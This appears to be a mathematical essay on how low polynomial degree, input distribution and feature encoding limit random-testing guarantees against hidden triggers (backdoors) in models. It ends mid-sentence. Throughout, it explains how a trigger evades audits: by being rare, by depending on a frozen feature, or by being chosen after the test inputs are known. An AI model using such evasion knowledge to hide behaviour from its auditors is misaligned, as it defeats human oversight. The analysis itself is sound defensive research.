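# How input distribution and encoding limit degree-based guarantees against hidden triggers

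## The argument that low-degree behaviour cannot be hidden

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a condition on a model's input that makes the model depart from its intended behaviour, while on every other input it behaves as intended. In the textbook case, an attacker trains an image classifier so that a small patch of fixed pixel values, placed over a fixed region of the picture, forces one chosen class whatever the rest of the picture shows. The classifier still responds normally to ordinary pictures, so trying it on them doesn't reveal the trigger. An auditor, who has to vouch for the model before others use it, would like to know whether some amount of testing can rule out such a trigger.

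The prospects for detecting hidden triggers in neural networks in general are poor. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers ReLU networks, a common kind that alternates weighted sums with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It proves that deciding whether such a network has a patch trigger is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ. The hardest problems in that class ask whether some choice (here, a patch) works for every possible completion (here, the rest of the picture), and complexity theorists generally expect them to be harder than NP-complete problems. This is a reason to look at restricted families of models whose behaviour is simple in some measurable sense, such as being described by a polynomial of low degree. The argument is that a low-degree function cannot go wrong on only a handful of inputs, so random testing should find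 the fault.

### Features, polynomials and degree

The first step in the argument is to turn each input into a list of n features, each with two possible values. A feature might record whether a pixel is black or white, or whether a certain word occurs in a message. The encoding is the rule that turns the raw input into this list. Writing the two values as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1 makes little difference, and the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) switches freely between the two. With n features there are 2^n possible inputs.

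Every function that assigns a number to each of these inputs is a polynomial in the features, and O'Donnell shows how to construct it. For each input a, the construction multiplies together the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2, one for each feature. A factor equals 1 if xᵢ agrees with aᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, so the product is 1 at a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each product by the function's value at a, then adding the results for all the inputs, gives the polynomial. No feature needs to appear squared, because the square of −1 or 1 is 1. Polynomials without squared features are called multilinear.

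Take the majority of three features, which outputs whichever of −1 and 1 occurs more often. The recipe produces eight products, one for each input. After expansion the terms with two features cancel, and what remains is

maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For example, with two 1s and one −1, the first three terms sum to ½ and the last term is ½, so the total is 1.

The degree of a function is the largest number of features multiplied together in any term of its polynomial. Majority of three therefore has degree 3, an example O'Donnell (2012) worked through in lecture notes also titled *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. For a fixed encoding, each function has exactly one multilinear polynomial, so rewriting the function cannot lower its degree. Current work on language-model architectures, such as *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), uses the same expansion and definition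 of degree.

The function that matters most for triggers is the AND of k features, which is 1 if all k conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the features take the values 0 and 1, this is the single term x₁x₂…xₖ. If they take the values −1 and 1, it is the product of the factors (1 + xᵢ)/2. Filmus (2025) points out in *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* that this product expands into 2^k terms, each with coefficient 2^-k. The degree is k either way. When all combinations of feature values are equally likely, the AND is true on a fraction 2^-k of inputs.

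The image patch is such an AND. If every pixel is either black or white, a three-by-three patch imposes nine conditions, so it has degree 9 and appears in one in 512 uniformly random pictures. Each additional pixel adds one to the degree and halves the share of pictures that contain the patch. An AND over all n features is true for exactly one input and has degree n. An AND trigger can therefore become rarer only by gaining degree, and the general argument extends this to all other functions.

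### The deviation

Write f for what the model does and r for the reference behaviour, that is, what it ought to do on each input. The deviation is the difference between them,

g(x) = f(x) − r(x),

and the trigger is the condition on x under which g(x) is not zero. Asking whether two polynomials agree everywhere by asking whether their difference is zero is the usual opening move in the field of polynomial identity testing. Oveis Gharan (2017), in *Schwartz-Zippel Lemma, Perfect Matching*, sets the problem up in just this way.

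If f and r both have degree at most d, so does g. Subtraction can change coefficients and cancel terms, but it never multiplies features together, so it cannot create a term of higher degree than those in f and r.

Both halves of that condition matter, though the one about the reference is easy to overlook. Suppose a model should refuse only one kind of request, which takes 40 features to describe, but instead answers everything. The model's behaviour is constant, so it has degree 0. The reference has degree 40, and so does the deviation, which appears on a fraction 2^-40 of uniformly random inputs. Random tests will almost never find this fault, which occurs because the model's behaviour is too simple to express the exception.

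A trigger and the deviation it causes can have different degrees. Suppose the reference is the majority of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the model gives the opposite answer whenever ten other features are all on. The trigger is an AND of degree 10. The deviation is −2 times the majority times that AND. The majority has degree 3 and shares no features with the AND, so the deviation has degree 3 + 10 = 13.

### From degree to a number of tests

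If g has degree at most d and is not zero everywhere, then it is nonzero at a uniformly random input with probability at least 2^-d. This is the DeMillo–Lipton–Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which *Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) lists among the basic facts about multilinear polynomials. An AND of d features meets the bound exactly, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. The paper's version allows outputs from any Abelian group (roughly, any collection of things that one can add and subtract), so it also covers a model that returns a list of real-valued scores.

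The auditor draws N inputs independently and compares the model with the reference on each. If the deviation appears on a fraction p of inputs, a single test misses it with probability 1 − p, and all N tests miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). To push this down to some small η, it is enough that

N ≥ ln(1/η) / p.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the same formula for AI evaluations in which the evaluator sees only the model's outputs, and adds that the first hit comes after 1/p tests on average. On its own the formula promises nothing, because the auditor does not know p. Srivastava's framework sets no lower limit on it: a trigger can be as rare as its maker likes, and the number of tests grows without end. Low degree supplies the missing limit. Putting p ≥ 2^-d into the formula gives

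N ≥ 2^d ln(1/η).

For d = 10 and η = 0.05 this comes to 1,024 × ln 20, or about 3,070 tests. For η = 0.01 it is about 4,720.

The number of tests required does not depend on n, the total number of features. Detecting a deviation of degree 10 takes 3,070 tests whether the encoding has fifty features or fifty thousand, which makes the argument attractive for models with enormous input spaces. However, the number of tests rises steeply with degree. The same confidence takes about 3.1 million tests at degree 20 and about 3.2 billion at degree 30. An auditor who can run a million tests can cover deviations up to degree 18.

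The bound is also conservative because it must hold for the worst function of each degree. In the majority example, the deviation has degree 13, and an auditor who knew only that would plan for about 24,500 tests. The trigger fires on one input in 1,024, so about 3,070 tests would have been enough.

The 95% figure means that if a deviation of degree at most 10 exists, the tests will miss it no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a model that passed is clean, which also depends on how likely a deviation was to begin with. The lemma gives a lower bound on the fraction of inputs where g is nonzero, but not on how large g is there. If both the model and the reference output only −1 or 1, every deviation is a full reversal and easy to see. But if the outputs are real numbers, the differences on the guaranteed 2^-d of inputs might be too small to notice.

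The argument so far assumes that the auditor knows the right answer on each test input. Without those answers, an auditor could try to reconstruct the model's whole behaviour from examples and then inspect the result. A theorem in O'Donnell's textbook shows that an algorithm can learn any two-valued function of degree d exactly, with high probability, from uniformly random examples, in time n^d multiplied by a polynomial in n and 2^d. This takes far more computation than checking a low-degree model against known answers, because the time now depends on n, the number of features. With 1,000 features, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible terms of ten features each.

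### An early version: Gur and Tamuz

*Testing Booleanity and the Uncertainty Principle* (Gur and Tamuz, 2012) gave an early explicit form of the argument, though it measured simplicity by the number of terms in the polynomial (with features valued −1 and 1) rather than by degree. Its main theorem states that a polynomial with at most s terms either outputs only −1 and 1 or outputs something else on at least a fraction 2/(s + 2)² of inputs. A polynomial with few terms therefore cannot depart from those two values at only a few points.

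The proof uses f² − 1, which is zero exactly where f equals −1 or 1. If f has s terms, f² − 1 has at most (s + 2)²/2 terms when multiplied out. Gur and Tamuz then apply a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For any function that is not zero everywhere, the number of inputs on which it is nonzero, times the number of terms in its polynomial, is at least 2^n, so a function with few terms must be nonzero on many inputs. Dividing by 2^n and by the number of terms gives the fraction in the theorem.

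For a polynomial with ten terms, the fraction is 1/72, and the formula for missed detections gives about 216 tests for 95% confidence. In general, the number of tests grows with the square of s. Gur and Tamuz show that any method needs at least a constant multiple of s tests, and they leave open the gap between this linear bound and the quadratic one.

The uncertainty principle applies directly to a deviation g. If g has at most s terms and is not zero everywhere, it is nonzero on at least 1/s of all inputs. This bound is sometimes stronger than the one from degree and sometimes weaker. The product of all n features has a single term, so the term count shows that it is nonzero on every input, while the degree bound gives only 2^-n. A weighted sum of 1,000 separate features has 1,000 terms but degree 1, so the degree bound is stronger, at 1/2 compared with 1/1,000.

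Gur and Tamuz discuss sabotage as one application. They cite an attack by Biham, Carmeli and Shamir on RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, in which an attacker secretly alters the hardware that someone uses to decipher messages. The altered hardware gives wrong outputs on very few inputs, and those outputs can expose the private key. The attack relies on the owner never stumbling on those inputs. Gur and Tamuz conclude that such an alteration is impossible within the class of functions with few terms, because these functions cannot "hide" elements among their outputs. The auditor's argument is the same, with a model in place of the hardware and a trigger in place of the bad inputs.

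The theorem may not apply to real decryption hardware, because a cipher that thoroughly scrambles its input is unlikely to be expressible as a polynomial with few terms. The probability in the theorem is also uniform over all 2^n inputs, so an owner gets the guarantee by testing the device on uniformly random inputs, but not by testing it on last month's messages.

### What the argument rests on

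The bound of 2^-d has the same restriction. The lemma assumes the uniform distribution, under which each feature is an independent fair coin toss. O'Donnell's textbook uses this distribution as the default for every probability. It is mathematically convenient, but the pixels in photographs and the words in messages are not independent and uniformly random. Other distributions need their own lemmas. Even the fairly mild change to inputs with a fixed number of 1s required a new theorem, which Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices*.

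The argument also depends on how inputs are encoded as features. If one feature records whether a message contains a certain password, a trigger on that password has degree 1. If the features describe individual letters, the same trigger may be an AND of dozens of features, with a degree in the dozens. A claim that a model has degree at most 10 therefore applies only to a particular set of features, and the meaning of "uniformly random input" also depends on that set.

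Lastly, the argument requires the deviation to be fixed before the auditor draws the tests. The expression (1 − p)^N assumes that each test has an independent chance of detecting the same deviation, so it no longer applies if an attacker who has seen the test inputs can choose a deviation that is zero on all of them.

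## When a low-degree deviation must be common

The bound of 2^-d has a more general form that holds even when features are biased and dependent, as long as the other features never fully determine a feature's value. Klivans and Meka (2017) proved it in *Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights*, while studying how to reconstruct the dependencies among many two-valued variables from random samples. They call a distribution δ-unbiased if every variable takes each of its two values with probability at least δ, whatever values the other variables have.

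If a distribution is δ-unbiased, someone who sees all but one feature of a random input cannot guess the remaining feature with more than 1 − δ confidence, no matter which feature it is or what values the others take. The uniform distribution has δ = ½, the largest possible value.

Dependence between features can make δ small even if each feature is common. Suppose one feature records whether a message contains "Francisco" and another whether it contains "San", and that 999 of every 1,000 messages with "Francisco" also contain "San". Then δ is at most 0.001. A trigger on "Francisco" without "San" has degree 2 and appears in at most one message in 1,000, no matter how common "Francisco" is.

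### The lemma and its proof

The lemma concerns the maximal terms of a polynomial. A term is maximal if no other term contains all of its features and at least one more. In x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₃, the maximal terms are x₁x₂ and x₃, while x₁ is not maximal because x₁x₂ contains it. Let the features take the values −1 and 1, let s be a polynomial without squared features, and let c be the coefficient of a maximal term whose features form the set I. Klivans and Meka prove that under any δ-unbiased distribution

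Pr[ |s(x)| ≥ |c| ] ≥ δ^|I|,

where |I| is the number of features in the term.

The proof is by induction on |I|. Suppose first that the maximal term has only one feature, xᵢ. No other term contains xᵢ, so the polynomial has the form

s = c·xᵢ + s′,

where s′ depends only on the other features. Once those are fixed, s has two possible values, s′ + c and s′ − c. They lie 2|c| apart, so at least one of them is at a distance of |c| or more from zero. Which one it is may depend on the other features. In either case, xᵢ takes the required value with probability at least δ, so |s| ≥ |c| with probability at least δ.

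Now suppose the term has several features, and that the lemma holds for all shorter terms. Pick one feature xᵢ from the term and collect everything that multiplies it:

s = xᵢ·q + s′,

where neither q nor s′ contains xᵢ. The polynomial q has a maximal term with one feature fewer and the same coefficient c, so by the induction hypothesis |q| ≥ |c| with probability at least δ^(|I|−1). For any fixed values of the other features, s is either s′ + q or s′ − q, and as before at least one of these has size |q| or more. Given those values, xᵢ makes the right choice with probability at least δ. Multiplying the two probabilities gives δ^|I|.

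Each step of the induction uses one property of the distribution, that xᵢ takes the required value with probability at least δ whatever the values of the other features, and the rest is algebra. The induction also needs the remaining features to form a δ-unbiased distribution, which follows from the same property. When xᵢ is ignored, each remaining feature's conditional probabilities are averages over the two values of xᵢ, and an average of probabilities that are all at least δ is also at least δ.

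The AND of two features shows the steps at work. With values −1 and 1 it is

¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂ = x₁·(¼ + ¼x₂) + (¼ + ¼x₂).

Here c = ¼ and q = ¼ + ¼x₂. With probability at least δ, x₂ equals 1, so q = ½. Given that, x₁ equals 1 with probability at least δ, and the whole expression is then 1. The trigger therefore appears with probability at least δ².

For an audit, s is the deviation g. Klivans and Meka use the lemma in much the same way. They apply it to the difference between the true polynomial and the one their algorithm has learned, to show that if the two give nearly the same predictions, the coefficients of the difference's maximal terms must be small. If g has degree d, any term with d features is maximal, so g is nonzero with probability at least δ^d. The number of tests that miss such a deviation with probability at most η becomes

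N ≥ ln(1/η) / δ^d.

The lemma also shows that a short maximal term gives a better bound than the degree does. The polynomial x₁x₂…x₁₀ + x₁₁ has degree 10, which for uniform inputs guarantees only that it is nonzero on at least one input in 1,024. But x₁₁ is a maximal term on its own, so the lemma gives a bound of ½, which is the exact fraction.

The lemma also guarantees a deviation of at least |c|, whereas the 2^-d bound allowed a real-valued model to deviate by amounts too small to notice. However, |c| may be small. An AND of ten features equals 1 when it is true, but its top coefficient is only 1/1,024, so the lemma guarantees a deviation of only 1/1,024.

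### Independent features, common and rare

With uniform inputs, δ = ½ and the lemma gives back the 2^-d bound, which an AND of d features meets exactly.

If features are independent but each is on with probability p, the other features say nothing about the covered one. It takes its rarer value with probability min(p, 1 − p), and this is δ. A deviation of degree d then appears with probability at least

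min(p, 1 − p)^d.

The bound is again exact for an AND. If p is below ½, the worst case is a trigger that fires only when d features are all on, which happens on a fraction p^d of inputs.

This bound weakens quickly when features are rare. Suppose each feature records a word that occurs in one message in a million, so p = 10^-6. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 3 million tests at degree 1 and about 3 trillion at degree 2. An auditor running 1,000 tests a second would need 50 minutes for the first audit and about 95 years for the second. Low degree is therefore of little practical help against a trigger made of two rare words, even though such a trigger is a very simple function.

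Features often differ in frequency, but the proof still works because each round uses the uncertainty of only one feature. If δᵢ is the smallest probability with which feature i takes either of its values, given any values of the other features, then the bound becomes the product of the δᵢ over the features in the maximal term. A trigger on one common word (δᵢ = 0.1) and one rare word (δᵢ = 10^-6) therefore appears on at least one input in ten million. Because the auditor doesn't know which features the maximal term contains, a guarantee against all deviations of degree d has to use the d smallest δᵢ. A feature that is frozen in the audit data has δᵢ = 0, so the bound is zero for every term that contains it.

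Some deviations built from rare features are easy to find because any one of many features can produce them. *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas* (Dinur, Filmus and Harsha, 2017) studies the sum of a large number of features valued 0 and 1, each on with a small probability p. Take 10,000 features with p = 10^-6. The sum has degree 1, and the general bound guarantees only that it is nonzero on at least one input in a million. It is actually nonzero on about 1% of inputs, since any of the 10,000 features is enough, so about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding a nonzero case. The sum is also almost always 0 or 1, because two features are on together in only about one input in 20,000.

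A model with exactly two possible outputs cannot depend on so many features. Nisan and Szegedy proved that a two-valued function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) features, a result that Dinur and colleagues use. For degree 3 that is 12 features, however many there are in total. If each is on in one input in a million, all 12 are off on at least 99.9988% of inputs, and the model gives the same output on all of these. An auditor who runs 3,000 random tests has about a 96% chance of seeing only that output, and would then learn very little about the model's ordinary behaviour, let alone about a trigger.

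### Features that depend on one another

The Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, is a standard way to represent dependence between pairs of two-valued variables. In the notation of Wu, Sanghavi and Dimakis (2018), in *Sparse Logistic Regression Learns All Discrete Pairwise Graphical Models*, the probability of an input x is proportional to

exp( Σᵢ<ⱼ Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢxᵢ ),

where the features take the values −1 and 1. A positive weight Aᵢⱼ makes features i and j tend to agree, a negative weight makes them tend to differ, and θᵢ pulls feature i towards one of its values. To measure the total pull on one feature, add the absolute values of its weights Aᵢⱼ and of θᵢ. The width λ of the model is the largest such total over all features.

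The width determines how predictable a feature can become. Wu and colleagues show that, given all the other features, the probability that xᵢ = 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 2(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + θᵢ).

Since z always lies between −2λ and 2λ, each value of xᵢ has probability at least 1/(1 + e^(2λ)). This is at least ½e^(−2λ), the simpler expression that Klivans and Meka use for δ.

For λ = 1, δ is about 0.068. A degree-3 deviation then appears on at least about 1 in 3,200 inputs, and about 9,700 tests give 95% confidence of detecting it. Using 1/(1 + e²) instead of the simpler expression raises δ to about 0.119 and cuts the number of tests to about 1,770.

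Features in such a model can be far from independent. Suppose they form a long chain in which each is linked to its two neighbours with weight ½ and every θᵢ is zero. The width is then 1. Neighbours agree about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for independent fair features. If both neighbours of a feature are on, the feature itself is off with probability 0.119, which is exactly the lower limit. A trigger that requires three consecutive features to be on, off and on still appears in about 3.6% of inputs, so 83 tests would be enough to find it. The bound is much more pessimistic because it assumes the least favourable surroundings for every feature in the trigger.

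Stronger dependence requires many more tests. Each increase of 1 in the width multiplies the number of tests by e^(2d), which is about 400 at degree 3, so a width of 3 takes about 1.6 billion tests. The table below gives the approximate number of tests needed for 95% confidence at several values of δ.

| Smallest conditional probability δ | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
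| 0.5 (uniform inputs) | 6 | 12 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.068 (Ising model, λ = 1) | 45 | 655 | 9,700 | 2.1 million |
| 0.01 | 300 | 30,000 | 3 million | 30 billion |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 3 trillion | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^30 |

Like the uniform bound, these figures do not depend on the total number of features.

What matters is therefore that each feature stays uncertain given the rest, not that the features are independent. An auditor cannot check for this uncertainty by counting how often each feature is on. If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and both are on in half of all inputs, each looks like a fair coin on its own, but either one determines the other, so δ = 0. The polynomial x₁ − x₂ has degree 1 and is zero on every input that can occur. Checking pairs of features isn't enough either. If three features valued −1 and 1 are uniformly random except that their product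 is always 1, any two of them are independent, but those two determine the third.

### Inputs with a fixed number of ones

A distribution with δ = 0 may still allow a good guarantee. Suppose each voter marks exactly 10 of 100 candidates on a ballot, and every such ballot is equally likely. Any 99 boxes determine the last one, so δ = 0 and the lemma of Klivans and Meka gives no guarantee. The 2025 theorem of Amireddy and colleagues covers inputs of this kind, which have n features, exactly k of them equal to 1 and the rest 0.

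Let t be the smaller of k and n − k. The theorem states that there is a constant γ > 0, the same for all n, k and d, such that the following holds whenever d ≤ k ≤ n − d and d ≤ t^γ. If a polynomial of degree d is not zero on every input with exactly k ones, then on a uniformly random input of this kind it is nonzero with probability at least

(t/n)^d · (1 − 1/t^γ).

Apart from the last factor, this is the bound for independent features that are each on with probability k/n. If exactly half of the features are on, the bound is close to 2^-d, almost as good as for uniform inputs.

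The theorem has to exclude polynomials that are zero on all of these inputs, because some of them have very low degree. The polynomial

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ − k

has degree 1 and is certainly not the zero polynomial, but it equals zero whenever exactly k features are on. If a model added this quantity to its score, no valid ballot would reveal the change, and no valid ballot would get a wrong score. The fault would appear only on a ballot with the wrong number of marks. This cannot happen under a δ-unbiased distribution with δ above zero, because then every combination of feature values has some chance of occurring.

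The restriction to k ones also blurs the meaning of degree. On these inputs,

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + … + x₁xₙ = (k − 1)x₁,

since if x₁ is on, exactly k − 1 of the others are on too. The left side looks like a polynomial of degree 2, but it describes a function of degree 1. The degree of a deviation on such a set is therefore the lowest degree of any polynomial that agrees with it there. As Amireddy and colleagues note, it never exceeds t, because every function on these inputs has a polynomial of degree at most t.

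In their proof for k = n/2, the missing uncertainty comes from pairs of features swapping values, since changing one feature alone would change the count. The proof divides the features into random pairs and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide which member is on and which is off. The coin tosses act as n/2 free features with a uniform distribution, and every resulting input has n/2 ones. The polynomial still has degree at most d on this smaller set of inputs, so the usual 2^-d bound applies unless the polynomial is zero on the whole set. Most of the proof shows that a random pairing is unlikely to make the polynomial zero in this way. For other values of k, the proof fixes some features at random so that half of the remaining ones are on.

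Because the theorem doesn't give a value for γ, it cannot tell an auditor how many tests to run. An earlier, weaker bound by the same group and a co-author can. It guarantees a probability of at least

C(n − 2d, k − d) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the ballots and a deviation of degree 2, this comes to 0.77%, or about 390 tests for 95% confidence. A trigger on two particular candidates both having marks appears on 0.91% of ballots, so the weaker bound is close to the best possible here. This trigger is also slightly rarer than the 1% that independent features would give, which shows why the theorem needs a correction factor.

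The older bound is much weaker when half the features are on, guaranteeing only about 4^-d. At degree 10, an auditor relying on it would plan for about 3 million tests instead of roughly 3,000. For degree 1, Amireddy and colleagues also prove a bound of (t − 1)/n for n ≥ 8, with no unspecified constant. On the ballots this bound is 9%, so the auditor would plan for 34 tests.

Being δ-unbiased is therefore sufficient for the argument but not necessary. However, the theorem on inputs with a fixed number of ones doesn't automatically extend to every set of inputs with that constraint, because it assumes that all arrangements of the k ones are equally likely. This excludes one-hot encodings, where each block of features contains exactly one 1.

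### Exact degree and approximate degree

All these bounds assume that the deviation has degree at most d, so every higher-degree term has a coefficient of exactly zero. A weaker assumption, which is easier to measure, is that the higher-degree terms contribute little on average. This weaker assumption gives no guarantee against rare triggers.

The usual measure is Fourier weight, which is the square of a term's coefficient when features are valued −1 and 1 and inputs are uniform. Filmus shows that the weights of all the terms add up to the average of f² (Parseval's identity), which is 1 if f outputs only −1 and 1. The total weight of all terms except the constant is the variance of f. *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021), which studies functions built as an OR of ANDs, calls a function ε-concentrated on a collection of terms if all the other terms together have weight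 at most ε.

Consider a model that outputs 1 on every input except when 20 particular features are all on, where it outputs −1. The reference behavior is to always output 1. A uniformly random input contains the trigger with probability 1 in 1,048,576. The model's variance is about 4 × 10^-6, so more than 99.999% of its Fourier weight lies on the constant term. By this measure it is almost a constant function, which would have degree 0, but its exact degree is 20. Finding the trigger with 95% confidence takes about 3.1 million random tests.

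The 20-feature trigger adds so little weight because Fourier weight is an average over inputs. If a model that outputs −1 or 1 gives the wrong answer on a fraction ρ of inputs, the deviation has size 2 there and 0 elsewhere, so its total weight is 4ρ. If the reference has degree at most d, all the model's weight above degree d comes from the deviation, so it cannot exceed 4ρ, however complicated the trigger is. A weight of at most 0.01 above degree d is therefore compatible with any trigger that appears on fewer than one input in 400.

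The same holds when the reference is itself only approximately simple. According to *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs*, if the average squared difference between two functions is ε₁ and one is ε₂-concentrated, the other is 2(ε₁ + ε₂)-concentrated on the same Fourier terms. For a trigger on one input in a billion, ε₁ is 4 × 10^-9. An auditor who estimates the coefficients from random inputs would get the same estimates as for the clean model unless one of those inputs contained the trigger.

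A theorem of Kindler and Safra shows that a two-valued function of approximately low degree is close to one of exactly low degree. In the version that Dinur and colleagues state, suppose a function with outputs −1 and 1 has weight ε above degree d, where ε is small enough for the given d. Then there is a function of degree at most d, also with outputs −1 and 1, whose average squared difference from the first is about ε or less. The squared difference is 4 wherever the two functions disagree, so they disagree on at most about ε/4 of inputs. The model is thus an exactly low-degree function plus some exceptions. If the reference also has low degree, random testing can find faults in the low-degree function, but the theorem places no lower limit on how rare the exceptions are. The theorem is also less precise for rare features, because the approximation gets worse as p shrinks.

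The argument can tolerate some approximation if the condition applies to the deviation itself rather than to the model. Filmus proves that if g takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and is nonzero on a fraction ρ of uniform inputs, then the weight of its terms up to degree d is at most

3^d · ρ^(3/2).

The total weight of g is ρ, so the share at degree d or below is at most 3^d·√ρ. A very rare event therefore has nearly all its weight on high-degree terms. For the 20-feature trigger, the share at degree 3 or below can be at most 2.6%, and is actually 0.13%. If at least half of a deviation's weight lies at degree d or below, the deviation must appear on at least a fraction 1/(4·9^d) of inputs. At degree 3, that is at least one input in 2,916, so about 8,700 random tests are enough to see the deviation at least once with 95% confidence.

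This guarantee can be used for deviations that are only roughly low-degree, provided that the model and the reference each have two possible outputs, so that half their difference takes the required values. But it is hard to justify assuming that a deviation is roughly low-degree. Measurements of the whole model's Fourier weight don't support that assumption, because a rare deviation contributes almost nothing to the total. An auditor would need a reason to believe that any deviation, however rare, would have only a small share of its own Fourier weight at high degree.

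Another valid version of the guarantee requires the approximation to hold on every input instead of on average. Suppose some polynomial h of degree at most d differs from the deviation by at most τ on every input, and h has a maximal term whose coefficient c satisfies |c| > τ. By the lemma of Klivans and Meka, |h| is at least |c| with probability at least δ^d, and on those inputs the deviation is at least |c| − τ in absolute value. The guarantee therefore allows small errors on every input, but not large errors on very few inputs. The 20-feature trigger has this second kind of error when approximated by the zero function, because the two differ by 2 on the inputs that activate the trigger even though their average squared difference is tiny.

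Random testing cannot establish exactness. Filmus discusses a test for whether a function with outputs −1 and 1 is a product of features. The test draws two random inputs x and y, multiplies them feature by feature to get a third input xy, and checks whether f(xy) = f(x)f(y). A product always passes. If a function passes with probability at least 1 − ε, it agrees with some product on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. Filmus points out that a test that examines only a few inputs can show that a function is close to such a product, but not that it is one. For example, a model that is a product of features except on one input in a billion fails each run with probability at most three in a billion, because each run examines only three inputs.

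An exact limit on the degree must therefore come from how the model is built. A decision tree that checks at most 10 features before giving an answer has degree at most 10, whatever its training data contained. If the reference also has degree at most 10, the 2^-d bound applies to every possible deviation. A network whose measured Fourier weight lies almost entirely at degree 10 or below has no such guarantee.

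## Features that never change in the audit inputs

A deviation of degree 1 can escape any number of tests if it depends on a feature that has the same value in every audit input. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, give the polynomial

x₁ + 1

as an example. It is zero on every input with x₁ = −1 and equals 2 on every input with x₁ = 1. If all inputs are equally likely, it is nonzero half the time, and six random tests have a 98% chance of finding it. But if all the auditor's inputs have x₁ = −1, a million tests reveal no more about it than one does.

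Such frozen features can arise by accident. Suppose x₁ records whether a message mentions a product that goes on sale next year. In messages collected this year, x₁ is always −1, so an audit that replays those messages cannot show what the model does when x₁ = 1.

The problem comes from two-valued features. For real-valued inputs, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if an error is a low-degree polynomial and is small under one distribution, it is often small under another as well. A nonzero polynomial in real variables cannot be zero throughout a region of positive volume. But when each feature is either −1 or 1, the polynomial x₁ + 1 is zero on half of all possible inputs, those with x₁ = −1.

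A frozen feature can also hide a far larger change than an added constant. If a reference r outputs −1 or 1 and does not depend on x₁, a model that outputs −x₁·r(x) agrees with the reference when x₁ = −1 and gives the opposite answer when x₁ = 1. The model's degree is only one higher than the reference's.

### Deviations that are zero on the whole audit set

An audit on a set S of inputs misses exactly those deviations that are zero everywhere on S. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, describe the functions that a given set of inputs cannot tell apart. If x₁ is always −1, the missed deviations are all those of the form

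(1 + x₁)·Δ(x),

where Δ can be any function at all. If x₁ and x₂ both vary but are never −1 together, the missed deviations are those of the form (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)·Δ(x). Other sets may need several such factors, each with its own Δ. Algebraists call the collection of all polynomials that are zero on S its vanishing ideal.

An audit's guarantee depends on the lowest degree among the nonzero polynomials in this collection. Suppose S contains every input except those with one particular combination of values for k features. A deviation that is zero on S can be nonzero only where that combination occurs, so it equals the AND of the k conditions times some function of the other features, and its degree is at least k. An audit that covers everything except one combination of values for ten features therefore rules out every deviation of degree 9 or less. If a single feature is frozen, k = 1 and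 the audit cannot rule out even all deviations of degree 1.

To cover degree d, S must contain every combination of values of any d features, because the AND of a missing combination has degree d and would go undetected. This condition is not sufficient. If S consists of all inputs with x₁x₂x₃ = 1, it meets the condition for d = 2, but the deviation x₁x₂ − x₃ has degree 2 and is zero on all of S, although it is nonzero on half of all possible inputs.

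### How many inputs rule out every deviation

A polynomial of degree at most d in n features has

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

possible terms, and so that many coefficients. For n = 100 and d = 2 this is 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051. Each audit input on which the deviation is zero gives one linear equation for the coefficients. With fewer than 5,051 equations there is always a solution other than all zeros, so some real-valued deviation of degree at most 2 passes every test, however carefully the auditor chose the inputs. For 1,000 features and degree 3, the minimum is about 167 million inputs.

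Abbe and colleagues consider a set of inputs that achieves this minimum, namely all inputs in which at most d features are −1 and the rest are 1. There are exactly as many of these inputs as terms of degree at most d. Among any d + 1 features, at least one is 1, so the product of the factors (xᵢ − 1) for those features is zero. Expanding the product lets us replace any term of degree d + 1 with lower-degree terms, and repeating this reduces every function on these inputs to a polynomial of degree at most d. The polynomial is unique because it has as many coefficients as there are inputs. A deviation of degree at most d that is zero on all these inputs must therefore be zero everywhere. For 100 features, 5,051 such inputs are enough to detect any nonzero deviation of degree at most 2, but not the AND of three features all being −1, which has degree 3.

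These numbers are much larger than the 12 uniform random tests that give a 95% chance of detecting a degree-2 deviation fixed before the tests are drawn. Once those 12 inputs are known, there is always a nonzero degree-1 deviation that is zero on all of them, because a degree-1 polynomial in 100 features has 101 coefficients and the inputs impose only 12 conditions.

If the model and the reference output only −1 or 1, far fewer tests are needed to rule out every wrong model at once. By the Nisan–Szegedy bound, a two-valued function of degree at most 2 depends on at most four features. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four features out of 100, and 65,536 two-valued functions of any four, so there are at most 2.6 × 10¹¹ candidate models. If the reference also has degree at most 2, each candidate that differs from it passes N uniformly random tests with probability at most (3/4)^N.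 With N = 102, the expected number of wrong candidates that pass is below 0.05. So with at least 95% probability, 102 random tests rule out every wrong model of degree at most 2, even if an attacker sees the tests before choosing a model.

None of this works with a frozen feature. If x₁ = −1 on every audit input, each term containing x₁ is just the negative of a term without it. Even an audit with all 2⁹⁹ such inputs yields only 4,951 independent equations for the 5,051 coefficients. The missing 100 correspond to the deviations

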